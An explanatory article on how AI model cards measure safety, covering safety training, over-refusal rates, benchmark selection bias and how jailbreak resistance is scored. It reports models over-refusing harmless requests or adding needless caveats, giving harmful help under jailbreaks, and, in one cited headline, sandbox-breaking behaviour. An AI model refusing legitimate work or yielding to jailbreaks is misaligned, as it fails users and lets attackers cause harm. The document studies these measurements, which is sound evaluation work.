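# How AI developers measure the effect of safety training and red-teaming in model cards, and what the figures leave out

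## What is a model card, and how does a safety percentage get into it?

A model card is a document that an AI developer publishes with a model to describe what the model is for, how the developer tested it and where it falls short. AI developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI publish model cards with their major releases. Some call theirs system cards, which also cover the product around the model. Much of a model card is about safety, such as how often the model handles harmful requests acceptably, how often it refuses harmless ones and how well it resists attempts to trick it. Most of these results are percentages. Each depends on how the developer trained the model, the system around the model during the test and several choices about how to run the test. A reader who doesn't know those choices can't tell what a score of 97% measures.

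### From two pages to two hundred

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, which they presented at a conference on fairness and accountability in January 2019. They described a card of one to two pages with nine sections, including basic details, intended use, test data, results, ethical considerations and caveats. Their main concern was software that works well on average but badly for particular groups, as face recognition had for darker-skinned women. They asked developers to break results down by group and, where possible, to include confidence intervals (the range within which the true value plausibly lies). In one of their two worked examples, a program that detects smiles in photographs wrongly labelled older men as smiling far more often than it did other groups, which a single accuracy figure would have hidden.

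"Model Cards for Model Reporting" also warns that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever creates it. It describes standardisation strict enough to prevent misleading results, intended or not, as unlikely in the near term, and recommends outside audits and adversarial testing as complements. The warning still applies, since the developer writes the card and usually runs most of the tests in it.

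Developers later began publishing cards for whole systems as well as single models. *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability* (Samadi, 2026) traces the public-facing system card to Meta, which introduced a prototype in 2022 with Instagram's feed ranking as an early example. Meta reasoned that a product can contain many models, ranking procedures and design decisions, and that a card for one model misses most of them. OpenAI's GPT-4 system card extended the name to general-purpose language models and described safety testing with more than fifty outside experts. Developers still use the two names inconsistently. Samadi notes that Google DeepMind often says "model card" for documents that contain a good deal of system-level safety information, so readers can't rely on the title to tell what a document covers.

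Model cards vary just as much in length. Google's *Explore a model card* outlines four parts (summary, usage and limitations, implementation, and evaluation) and puts red teaming under evaluation "where relevant". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long and covers seven areas, from weapons-related risks to model welfare.

Whether developers publish model cards has depended largely on their own promises. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to disclose its models' capabilities, limitations and risk assessments. In April 2025 the company described the documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro as "forthcoming", and a week later it had still not published a card. Regulation has since become a factor too. Anthropic lists California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code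 of practice for general-purpose AI among the regimes its compliance framework covers.

Developers can change a model card after publishing it. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card (2026) says the company may add updated evaluations as it revises the model. The change log at the start of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) records that OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a test of health advice nineteen days after publication because it had misconfigured the original run. Any quoted figure should therefore include the date of the card's version.

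### How developers train for safety

A developer first trains a language model to predict the next word in a large body of text. The resulting model can continue a request for a poison recipe about as readily as one for a bread recipe. Safety training is everything the developer does afterwards to make the model handle harmful requests safely. Companies keep most of the details private, but the standard method is well known and has four steps.

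Safety training begins with example answers. People, or an existing model, write good replies to a range of prompts, including harmful ones, and training adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make similar replies more probable. The next stage uses preference judgements, in which the model produces two replies to one prompt and a judge picks the better one. The judge may be a person, and Anthropic recruits crowd workers through data-work platforms for this "preference selection". The judge may also be another AI model that compares the two replies against written principles.

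People can't judge the millions of replies that training requires, so in the third step the developer fits a reward model: a second model that gives any reply a score, r, meant to predict the judges' choices. The usual assumption is

P(judge prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Two replies with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A 2-point lead raises a reply's chance to about 88%. The developer tunes the reward model to make the judges' actual choices as probable as possible.

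The last step is reinforcement learning. The model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. In the common version the quantity to maximise is

average score − β × (distance from the model before this step)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Without a penalty the model tends to drift towards odd replies that exploit the reward model's mistakes. The whole procedure goes by the name reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It is one part of safety training and rarely the only one. Samadi lists rule-based reward models beside RLHF in OpenAI's account of GPT-4, and OpenAI also trains its newer models to reason at length before they reply, which it credits with helping them follow its safety policies.

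The goal of safety training has also changed. Earlier training mostly taught models to choose between helping fully and refusing outright, which works badly when the same question could come from a nurse or a poisoner. With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced what it calls safe completions, in which the model gives as much help as it safely can and withholds the rest. Outright refusals are easy to count when calculating a safety percentage, but someone has to judge the content of a partial answer to decide whether it was safe, and must do so thousands of times.

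The change also explains why the main safety metric gives a refusal the same score as a careful, useful partial answer. OpenAI counts a response as a safe completion unless its policies disallow it, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. To interpret the safe response rate, readers therefore also need a figure for how often the model wrongly refuses harmless requests.

### Red-teaming, and the way back into training

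Red-teaming means trying to make a model misbehave so that its developer can find and fix its weaknesses. One method is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets the model to give help its developer trained it to withhold. Another is prompt injection, an instruction meant to override those the model should follow, sometimes hidden in a web page or email that the model reads for a user.

People did the first red-teaming, and subject experts, crowd workers, specialist firms and government institutes still do it. They are inventive but slow and expensive, so developers have added automated red-teaming, in which one model writes attacks against another, reads the replies and tries again. OpenAI's system, GPT-Red, produces attacks both for training the new model to resist them and for the tests whose results go into the card.

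Red-teaming and repair follow a rough cycle. Red-teamers find an attack that works, and the developer trains the model on similar cases or changes the safeguards around it. The developer then repeats the old attacks to check that the repair worked, and the red-teamers look for new ones. Repairs don't always last from one model to the next. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI as saying that it adjusted two later models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after it saw jailbreak resistance decline.

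This feedback makes models safer but their scores harder to interpret. If the attacks in a test resemble those used in training, a high score may mean only that the model has learned to recognise that type of attack. To address this, OpenAI draws half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests from a "held-out" attacker, one that contributed nothing to the training data. This gives better evidence than a test made only of familiar attacks, but it still leaves out attacks that an attacker unlike either of OpenAI's might devise.

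### Safeguards in the model and around it

Training produces model-level safeguards, which are learned behaviours encoded in the model's weights. Developers also place system-level safeguards around the model: classifiers that screen requests or replies, monitoring of use, and rules about which accounts may do what.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights but different safeguards. Fable is open to everyone and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic relaxes some of them in Mythos for users it has vetted. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the next version. When Fable 5.2's classifiers block a request, an older model answers instead, either Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity or Opus 5 for biology, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with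 stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A safe reply from the older model doesn't show how Fable itself would have replied.

A safety figure can describe the model alone or the model together with its safeguards. OpenAI runs its main safety tests without system-level safeguards, because it wants the model's own behaviour to meet its standard. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 likewise gives results for the model as an agent (software that carries out tasks with tools) without the additional safeguards that Anthropic applies in production. Readers can multiply the failure rates of the model and a safeguard to get a combined rate only if the failures are independent. If the model fails on 5% of attacks and a classifier misses 10%, the combined rate is 0.5% when the failures are independent, but 5% when the classifier misses every attack that succeeds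 against the model.

### The five choices behind a figure

The arithmetic itself is short:

safe response rate = acceptable replies / replies tested

The hard part is deciding what to count. For example, a man might write that his former girlfriend has moved away and blocked his number, and ask how to find her new address.

The developer first chooses which prompts go into the test. OpenAI builds its "Production Benchmarks" to resemble difficult conversations from real use. It chose cases where its existing models were not yet responding ideally, because its older tests had become relatively saturated (models scored too near the maximum to tell apart). The man's request would qualify if an earlier model had handled it badly. OpenAI warns that error rates on such a set do not represent average traffic. A random sample of everyday conversations would contain few requests like his, and almost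 any model would score well on it. The developer also decides whether the request stands alone or follows ten messages in which he has described his anger at her.

A safety result applies only to the model version and settings that were tested. Developers save several snapshots of a model during training, and often a helpful-only version without the safety training. They can test with or without the system prompt, the standing instructions that a product places before every conversation. Anthropic found that the safety instructions in its chat product's system prompt improved Mythos 5.1's handling of harmful requests. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) states that the company tested the model in single-agent mode unless otherwise noted, although the model also has a multi-agent mode. To learn how much of a good result comes from the safety training, developers have to compare versions.

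**How many attempts?** Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same request can get different replies. Suppose the developer submits it ten times, and one reply contains a step-by-step method for tracing the woman. A single try would have had a nine-in-ten chance of passing, and the average over all ten tries is 90%. OpenAI uses a stricter rule in its tests with persistent attackers, where the model succeeds only if it avoids unsafe help in every attempt up to a set number. If that number is ten, the request scores zero.

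The score also depends on the grader. A person, or more often another model, marks each reply. Suppose six of the nine better replies are refusals, and the other three decline to look for the woman but explain in general terms how people-search websites work. Switching from a lenient grader that passes all nine to a strict one that passes only the refusals lowers the score for this request from 90% to 60%, even though the model hasn't changed. Graders also make plain mistakes, which change the score without being visible in it.

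A safety percentage depends on how the developer averages the results. Suppose a test has 900 requests about illegal drugs, of which the model handles 99% acceptably, and 100 about tracking people, of which it handles 80% acceptably. Pooling all the requests gives 97.1%, while averaging the two category scores gives 89.5%. The percentage also depends on which replies are marked. OpenAI's standard tests mark only the final reply in a conversation, while its simulated conversations on mental health mark every message from the model and report the share that complies with policy. If one of twenty such messages is dangerous and the rest comply, the share is still 95%.

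The same five choices lie behind most of the safety figures that developers print, which fall into a few families.

| Family of figures | Question |
|---|---|
| Safe response rate (also "harmless response rate", "safe completion rate" or "not_unsafe") | How often does the model handle a harmful request acceptably? |
| Over-refusal rate | How often does it refuse a harmless request? |
| Jailbreak resistance, static | How often does it withstand a fixed list of known attacks? |
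| Jailbreak resistance, adaptive | How often does it withstand an attacker who reads its replies and tries again? |
| Prompt-injection attack success rate | How often does a planted or overriding instruction take control of the model? |
| Refusal of malicious agent tasks | How often does it decline harmful work when it can act through tools? |
| Red-team findings | What did skilled attackers manage to get, and with how much effort? |
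| Results for a helpful-only version | What could the model do for a malicious user without its safety training? |

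## How often does the model handle harmful requests safely, and how often does it refuse harmless ones?

A model can reach a safe response rate of 100% by refusing everything, so developers pair that figure with the over-refusal rate:

over-refusal rate = harmless requests wrongly refused / harmless requests tested

A model can just as easily achieve a perfect over-refusal rate by helping with everything, but its safe response rate would then be zero. The two figures should preferably come from the same version of the model with the same settings.

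Even a small over-refusal rate matters because harmless requests far outnumber harmful ones. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 requests are harmful, and a model handles 99% of those safely but refuses 1% of the harmless ones. It would give one harmful answer and refuse 999 harmless requests. Lowering the over-refusal rate to 0.1% would reduce those refusals to about 100.

Harmless and harmful requests can look alike, so improving one rate tends to worsen the other. Röttger and colleagues designed a test called XSTest around this problem in 2023. It has 250 harmless prompts, including one about how to kill a Python process (stop a running program), and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. A model that only reacts to words such as "kill" will refuse many of the harmless prompts along with the unsafe ones. Meta published similar figures for its Llama 3 models in 2024, a violation rate (the share of replies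 that broke its safety policy) and a false refusal rate. Current model cards report much the same two figures under different names.

### Anthropic's single-turn tests

In a single-turn test, the developer sends the model one request and grades its one reply. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.1 gives results for two sets of such requests, one of clear violations of the company's usage policy and one of harmless requests on sensitive subjects. Anthropic ran each set in the model's standard mode and with extended thinking, in which the model reasons for longer before it replies.

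| | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless response rate, overall | 97.27% (± 0.43) | 98.76% (± 0.29) |
| Standard mode | 96.88% | 98.45% |
| Extended thinking | 97.67% | 99.06% |
| Over-refusal rate, overall | 0.05% (± 0.07) | 0.08% (± 0.09) |
| Standard mode | 0.09% | 0.13% |
| Extended thinking | 0.01% | 0.04% |

On these prompts, Opus 4.1 responded safely to 98.76% of harmful requests, up from 97.27% for Opus 4, so the rate of harmful replies fell by more than half, from 2.73% to 1.24%. Refusals of harmless requests rose from five in 10,000 to eight, a change well within the margin of error.

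The overall figures average the standard and extended thinking modes, which can hide how much the mode matters. Turning on extended thinking raised Opus 4's harmless response rate by 0.79 points, about half the 1.57 points gained by moving to Opus 4.1 and staying in standard mode. The standard-mode figures are more relevant than the overall ones for someone who plans to use only that mode.

Anthropic describes these tests as an abridged version of its usual set, which it ran only in English because Opus 4.1 was a small update. It concludes that the model does not over-refuse "these known benign requests". However, a test made up of clear violations and known harmless requests leaves out the requests that even the developer would struggle to classify, where a model is most likely to be too strict or too lenient.

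### Longer conversations

People who want harmful help can work towards it over several messages, starting with innocent questions and adding a cover story before making the real request. Multi-turn tests therefore score the model over a whole conversation.

Single-turn scores are a poor guide to how a model behaves in multi-turn conversations. If each reply to a harmful message had an independent 1.24% chance of being harmful, a conversation with 20 such replies would contain at least one harmful reply 22% of the time (1 − 0.9876²⁰). In practice, failures aren't independent. One harmful reply may make another more likely, but the model may also respond more safely once earlier messages have revealed what the user wants.

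Anthropic also compared Opus 4.1 with Opus 4 in long simulated conversations, as part of a behavioural audit. An auditor model based on Opus 4 held 1,160 conversations of 24 to 64 turns with each model, using 290 starting instructions for extreme scenarios, such as a user seeking help to acquire nuclear weapons. A model then scored the transcripts from 1 to 10 on several kinds of behaviour, including cooperation with misuse. The share of transcripts that scored above 5 for cooperation with misuse was about 25% lower for Opus 4.1 than for Opus 4.

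The update more than halved harmful replies to single requests but reduced cooperation in long conversations by about a quarter. The two tests used different scenarios and scoring, so their figures should not be expected to match. But a reader who saw only the single-turn result would have overestimated the improvement in extreme cases. Anthropic warns against relying on the audit's absolute scores, because they depend heavily on which scenarios the auditor ran, and treats only the differences between models as informative.

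Later cards contain larger changes. According to *Section 8*, an online summary of the appendix to Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model responded appropriately in 94% of multi-turn tests on suicide and self-harm, up from 64% for Claude Opus 4.6. This was the largest improvement among ten risk categories. The summary attributes it to updated graders that check, among other things, whether the model refers the user to crisis services. The two percentages don't show whether both models were graded by the same rules. If they were, the model itself must have changed a great deal, but if not, some of the 30-point gain came from the grading.

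*Section 8* also reports that Mythos Preview refused 0.04% of harmless requests related to child safety, compared with 0.67%, or about one in 150, for Opus 4.6. Such requests can come from parents, teachers and social workers, who all have reasons to ask about grooming and abuse.

Newer models don't always score better. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5.5 rarely over-refused but had a slightly lower single-turn harmless response rate than Claude Opus 5, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. In multi-turn tests, the model improved in conversations about biological weapons but got worse in those about tracking and surveillance and about influence operations. Anthropic described the results overall as "broadly comparable", which is fair as an average but leaves out the decline in surveillance conversations that would matter to someone mainly concerned about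 stalking.

### When the scores reach the ceiling

A safe response rate of 98.76% leaves little room to measure further improvement. A successor that produced half as many harmful replies would score only 0.62 percentage points higher. The over-refusal rate is even closer to its limit of zero. In a test of 2,500 harmless requests, a rate of 0.08% would mean two refusals, and badly written prompts or marking errors could explain both.

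Developers have responded to this saturation by writing harder tests. Anthropic added "new, higher-difficulty assessments" of its safeguards with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. OpenAI introduced the Production Benchmarks, a set of difficult conversations from real use.

OpenAI also tested GPT-5.4 Thinking on prompts meant to represent ordinary use. It estimated that 99.9534% of the model's outputs would not violate OpenAI's harassment policy, even without other safeguards. That is roughly one violation in 2,100 outputs. OpenAI based the estimate on people's conversations with an earlier model, GPT-5.2 Thinking.

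The 99.9534% is more relevant to a typical user than a Production Benchmark score, but it is a weaker measure of how the model handles requests to harass someone, because most conversations have nothing to do with harassment and all of those count as successes. Suppose that every violation came in answer to a request for harassing material. If one output in 20 answered such a request, the 99.9534% would mean that the model failed on about 1% of those requests. If only one in 1,000 did, the same percentage would mean that it failed on 47%. A test set made entirely of difficult cases avoids this problem but doesn't describe ordinary use.

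The Production Benchmarks leave more room for models to differ. With its August 2026 updates to GPT-5.6, OpenAI published the following safe completion rates, among others. (Instant, Sol and Luna are names of models within a generation.)

| Model | Violent illicit behaviour | Nonviolent illicit behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 90.1% | 93.4% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 91.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 95.9% | 98.4% |
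| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 96.7% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 95.9% | 99.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August | 95.7% | 99.0% |

In the nonviolent category, unsafe replies fell from 6.6% for GPT-5.3 Instant to 0.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so this part of the harder test is already close to its maximum score too. In the violent category, the June update of GPT-5.5 Instant scored highest, and both newer models scored slightly lower. The score for a third category, extremism, fell from 94.3% for GPT-5.3 Instant to 92.5% for the first GPT-5.5 Instant, while the other two categories improved.

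The score for violent illicit behaviour also rose more with updates than with the change of model number. It rose by 1.2 points from GPT-5.3 Instant to the first version of GPT-5.5 Instant, and by another 5.4 points from that version to the June update, which kept the same name apart from the label. "GPT-5.5 Instant" could therefore mean a model that failed on about one in 11 of these prompts or one that failed on about one in 30.

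OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra performed "on par with or better than" GPT-5.6 Sol in all safety evaluations, but "on par" can include slightly lower scores. In tests that combined text with images, Astra scored below Sol on hateful content. OpenAI describes the decline as not statistically significant, which means that chance could explain it, not that the two models are equally safe.

OpenAI supplemented the main benchmark with several tests of situations that the benchmark covers poorly or not at all. In one group, on self-harm and violence, the model usually has to infer the user's intent from the whole conversation, because no single message reveals it. Another group grades the model's actions as an agent, because a model can take a harmful action and then write an acceptable final message. A third tests whether the model applies stricter rules to users under 18.

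The test conditions differ among these groups, though their results appear close together in the card. OpenAI ran the main benchmark without system-level safeguards, but ran the under-18 tests with its protections for that age group. It also tested the self-harm and violence conversations with "safety context", a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations. A score with safety context measures the model plus that safeguard, so it isn't directly comparable to a score for the model alone.

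### Why a test made of old failures favours the new model

Choosing prompts that existing models handled badly makes a test harder, but it also biases the comparison between old and new models. Suppose that an old model and a new one each fail on 10% of 1,000 prompts. Their failures are independent of each other, and each model always gives the same result on the same prompt. The expected results look like this:

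| | Old model passes | Old model fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model passes | 810 | 90 | 900 |
| New model fails | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The developer now wants a harder test, so it keeps only the 100 prompts that the old model failed. The old model therefore scores 0% on this test, while the new model passes 90 of the prompts and scores 90%. Both models fail 100 of the original 1,000 prompts, but on a chart of the harder test, the new model would look like a large improvement. The chart would leave out the new model's 90 new failures, which are all among the 900 prompts that the developer removed.

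The bias can also favor the old model. If the developer had instead kept the 100 prompts that the new model failed, the new model would have scored 0% and the old one 90%. To check for this bias, a developer could build a separate test from each model's failures and run both models on both tests. If the new model is safer, the developer should find fewer failures to include in its test.

Both assumptions in the example exaggerate the effect, and relaxing them shows what it depends on. Two models from the same company share much of their training and will often fail on the same prompts. In general,

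new model's score on the old failures = 1 − P(new model fails, given that the old model failed)

On a test made up of prompts the old model failed, the new model would score 50% instead of 90% if it repeated half of those failures, and zero if it repeated all of them. A high score may therefore mean that the new model is safer, or only that it fails on different prompts.

The other assumption was that failures are repeatable. In practice, a prompt that produced a bad reply once may produce a good one next time. In the extreme case, every prompt has a 10% chance of failure on every try. If the developer runs the old model once, keeps the 100 prompts that failed, and runs the same model on them again, its score rises from 0% to about 90% without any change to the model. A new model with the same failure rate would also score about 90%, so in this case the comparison would be fair as long as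 the developer ran both models afresh on those prompts.

Real tests fall somewhere between these cases. GPT-5.3 Instant scores 90% or more in each of the categories above, not zero as in the example. One likely reason is that OpenAI selected conversations in which existing models were "not yet giving ideal responses", and a reply can be less than ideal without breaking a policy. Randomness probably contributes too, as does any difference between the models in the table and those used to select the cases. OpenAI identifies the models used for selection only as "our existing models", so outsiders can't work out how much of the bias remains.

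OpenAI acknowledges the effect in a related test, which uses a fixed set of jailbreaks. Two older models score lower on it than Astra, and OpenAI says this is expected because the jailbreaks came from attacker models instructed to defeat past GPT models. The same caution applies to the gains on the Production Benchmarks, because OpenAI chose those prompts partly based on older models' weaknesses.

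The benchmarks are still useful for checking whether a new model repeats an earlier model's failures, and a high score is good evidence that those particular problems are now rarer. But it can't show how many new problems have replaced them. To find that out, the developer needs a fresh sample that it chose without looking at how either model performed. The bias probably affects a comparison between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna less than a comparison of either with GPT-5.3 Instant, because OpenAI published results for the two together and is less likely to have picked the prompts from only one model's failures.

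### Plotting safety against helpfulness

OpenAI plots its results for harmful and harmless requests together in what it calls the Safety Pareto chart. Each model is a point, with one axis showing how often it handles harmful requests safely and the other showing how helpful it is on legitimate ones. The name comes from the economist Vilfredo Pareto. A change is a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one thing better and nothing worse.

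Suppose a model handles 95% of harmful requests safely and helps properly with 90% of legitimate ones. A successor at 97% and 92% is a Pareto improvement. A successor at 99% and 85% is not, because it gains safety by turning away more legitimate users. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how bad the harmful answers would have been, which the chart doesn't show.

OpenAI reports a Pareto improvement for Astra over both GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5, and says Astra is less likely to refuse harmless requests or to attach excessive or judgmental caveats. Because it takes caveats into account, helpfulness is a broader measure than the over-refusal rate. If a nurse asks about a dangerous dose and gets the answer after three paragraphs of warnings, the over-refusal rate doesn't count that as a failure, even though the warnings made the response less helpful.

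This is stronger evidence of progress than a higher safe response rate alone, because a model can't achieve it just by refusing more. But the selection effect can still inflate scores on the safety axis if the harmful prompts come from older models' failures. Each axis also combines many categories, so a model can improve on both axes while getting worse at handling requests about extremism, for example.

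When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 as an agent on security tasks, the model helped with harmless and dual-use tasks (those with both legitimate and harmful uses) more often than any other model in the comparison, but it also refused malicious requests least often. Either result alone would give an incomplete picture, since both are consistent with a model that is more willing to help with security work of any kind. Anthropic ran these tests without its production safeguards, which it relies on to stop some of the requests that the model accepts.

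Developers can also move a model along this trade-off deliberately. OpenAI trained Astra so that it can refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users whom the company has flagged as potentially high risk. Astra therefore has at least two safe response rates and two over-refusal rates, depending on the user. thezvi noted that when OpenAI adjusted the refusal boundaries of the GPT-6.2 models, it may have improved their safety scores while making them refuse more legitimate requests.

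Classifiers around a model can block harmless requests that the model would have answered. An over-refusal rate for the model alone leaves out these false positives, though a user may not care whether the model or a classifier refused. With Opus 5.5, Anthropic chose a temporarily wider safety margin against cyber jailbreaks while it works to reduce its classifiers' false positives.

Anthropic later reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing, according to Help Net Security. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If those two categories account for all the blocks, the three percentages imply that about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks concerned cybersecurity. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. If so, the change would make the model more helpful without making it less safe.

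A count of blocks doesn't measure the over-refusal rate. Suppose Fable 5.1 blocked 1,000 requests and Fable 5.2 blocked 450 of them. If all 550 released requests were harmless, users gained a lot and lost nothing. If 50 were harmful, the classifiers became more permissive as well as more accurate. Someone has to judge each released request to tell the difference, and the 55% figure doesn't include that judgement.

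### What the percentages leave out

Developers often don't report how many prompts they used. Anthropic gives no count for the Opus 4.1 tests, but if the margins of error are ordinary 95% margins, they correspond to roughly 2,800 replies to harmful requests in each mode. Those could be replies to 2,800 different prompts or to 280 prompts that Anthropic sent ten times each. The second test would cover a much narrower range of requests, but readers can't tell from the percentage which one Anthropic ran.

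Cards also tend to omit the share of prompts in each category and language. If 5% of the harmful prompts in a test were in languages other than English, a model that gave harmful answers to 0.3% of the English prompts and 20% of the others would have an overall safe response rate of 98.7%, almost the same as Opus 4.1's 98.76%. Anthropic tested Opus 4.1 only in English, so its test couldn't have detected a gap like that. Testing only in English is reasonable for a small update, but the 98.76% applies only to English.

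The safe response rate doesn't show how bad the failures were, because it counts every unacceptable reply equally. If one model responds to 1,000 prompts with ten crude insults, and another responds with nine insults and a workable method for poisoning a water supply, but both handle the rest safely, both score 99%. Separate scores for each category show whether the failures involved insults or weapons, but a category such as "violent illicit behaviour" still covers a wide range of harm. A developer could grade the severity of each failure or describe the worst ones.

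Developers usually keep the prompts private, and they have good reasons. Some prompts would help attackers, and Production Benchmarks come from real people's conversations. Publishing a test also makes it easier for later models to learn the expected answers in training. But when the prompts are private, outsiders have to take the developer's word that the harmful ones were difficult and the harmless ones were really harmless. XSTest is public, so anyone can read its 450 prompts and repeat the test, but any developer can also train a model to pass it.

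## How is resistance to jailbreaks scored?

Developers score resistance to jailbreaks by disguising harmful requests and counting how often the model gives unsafe help. In a static test, the developer collects the attacks in advance and sends every model the same list. In an adaptive test, the attacker reads each reply and changes its approach, so every model faces different attacks. Static tests are easy to repeat and make models easy to compare, but they only cover attacks that someone has already thought of. Adaptive tests are closer to what a determined person would do, though their results depend heavily on the attacker's skill.

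OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, includes a static jailbreak test. The company's card for GPT-6 Astra includes a newer static test and an adaptive one.

| | GPT-5.2, static | GPT-6 Astra, static | GPT-6 Astra, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes in | Known jailbreaks inserted into harmful requests | A fixed set of prompts that attacker models wrote | Conversations with attackers that react to the replies |
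| What the grader checks | Does the reply break OpenAI's policies? | Did the model refuse to give unsafe help? | Could the reply meaningfully help someone do harm? |
| What comes out | Share of replies that were not unsafe | Share of attacks refused, with a 95% confidence interval | Success rate for each number of attempts allowed |

### Known jailbreaks

The GPT-5.2 test is an adaptation of StrongREJECT, which Souly, Lu, Bowen and colleagues introduced in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024). They were worried that earlier tests exaggerated how well jailbreaks worked. A model might begin its reply with "Sure, here's how" and follow it with nonsense, and many tests counted that as a success for the attacker. StrongREJECT has 313 harmful prompts and a grader that also judges the quality of the answer:

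score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 1 if the model refused and 0 if it didn't, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A refusal scores zero, and a willing answer that is vague and implausible scores close to zero. Souly and colleagues found that many jailbreaks made models more willing to answer but made their answers worse.

OpenAI kept the idea of applying known jailbreaks to harmful requests and changed most of the rest. It inserts the jailbreaks into prompts from its own safety tests, and its graders check whether the reply breaks company policy. A reply that breaks the policy therefore counts as a failure even if it would be useless to the attacker. OpenAI also reversed the score, so higher is better.

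OpenAI also removed every example on which all its models, including the older GPT-4o, were consistently safe, because the test was otherwise "highly saturated". It reported these scores on what was left:

| Model | Replies that were not unsafe |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 Instant, October version | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 97.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 87.8% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 95.9% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 97.5% |

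Removing the easy examples lowers every score and widens the gaps between models. If the models would have passed everything that OpenAI removed, then

score on the full set = share removed + (1 − share removed) × score on the filtered set

If OpenAI removed 80% of the examples, GPT-5.2 Instant's 87.8% would correspond to 97.6% on the full set, and GPT-5.1 Instant's 97.6% to 99.5%. The gap would shrink from about ten points to two. Both versions of the result are correct, but OpenAI doesn't report the share it removed, so readers can't convert one into the other or compare these scores with results on the original StrongREJECT.

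The formula assumes that a new model still passes the examples that older models handled safely. If OpenAI chose the examples before GPT-5.2 was ready, the test would miss any new failures among the removed examples. The previous section describes this selection effect.

Even so, the test detected a rise in unsafe replies, from 2.4% for GPT-5.1 Instant to 12.2% for GPT-5.2 Instant. OpenAI investigated and attributed some of the errors to the grader. The rest appeared to be a real decline on some requests in its "illicit" category, which it said it would look into for future updates. It didn't say how much of the rise each cause explained.

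In the same card's Production Benchmarks, GPT-5.2 Instant scored 82.7% on difficult illicit requests from real use, down from 85.3%. Nobody could have predicted a fivefold rise in successful jailbreaks from that decline. A fixed list of attacks is well suited to catching this kind of regression because both versions face the same prompts.

### Attacks written by other models

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI assembled a fixed set of jailbreaks on biology, violence and cybersecurity. Attacker models, including GPT-Red, wrote the prompts under instructions to get past earlier GPT models. As in its main safety tests, OpenAI left out the system-level safeguards, so a prompt that works in this test might still fail in ChatGPT.

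Astra refused a high proportion of these attacks, more than GPT-5.5 Thinking or GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the system card, gives figures for the cybersecurity part of the comparison. On the company's "set of cyber jailbreak evaluations", Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol 59%. The share of requests not refused fell from 41% to 8.5%, a reduction of almost four-fifths.

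The selection effect may account for some of that improvement if attacker models generated the cyber prompts to beat earlier models, as they did for the system card's static set.

The 8.5% is an average over a list of jailbreaks, so it also doesn't give the chance that an attacker succeeds. Attackers don't pick from a list at random. If 17 of 200 jailbreaks work, the average success rate is 8.5%, but an attacker who knows which 17 work will use one of those. This matters more if the working jailbreaks are universal, meaning that each works for most harmful requests in a domain, than if each works for only one request, but the percentage is the same in both cases.

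OpenAI gives 95% confidence intervals for the static results in Astra's system card. A score of 91.5% on 400 prompts, for example, would have an interval of roughly 89% to 94%. The interval accounts for chance variation in the prompts the attackers wrote and in the model's replies, but not for a different attacker, so someone with a new approach could push the score far below 89% without contradicting it.

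### Attackers that respond to the model

OpenAI also tested Astra against adaptive attackers derived from its internal red-teaming exercises. These attackers converse with the model. They can begin with innocent questions to find out what it will discuss, then respond to its answers and change strategy when it refuses.

The grader marks replies by whether they could meaningfully help someone carry out a harmful request. This is closer to the original StrongREJECT than the policy check in the GPT-5.2 test, because a useless answer doesn't count as a successful jailbreak.

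OpenAI then calculates what it calls the worst-case defender success rate. The attacker gets n attempts, and the model succeeds only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all of them. OpenAI plots this rate against n, and it can only stay level or fall as n grows.

Suppose a developer tests a model on 100 harmful requests and allows ten attempts at each. The attacker succeeds on the first attempt for six requests, on the second for five more, on the third for three more, and between the fourth and the tenth for four more.

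| Attempts allowed | Requests on which the model has held out | Defender success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94 | 94% |
| 2 | 89 | 89% |
| 3 | 86 | 86% |
| 10 | 82 | 82% |

A developer could report only the first row or only the last, and either figure would be true. It could also average over all 1,000 attempts. If 40 of them succeeded, the average resistance would be 96%, higher than any figure in the table.

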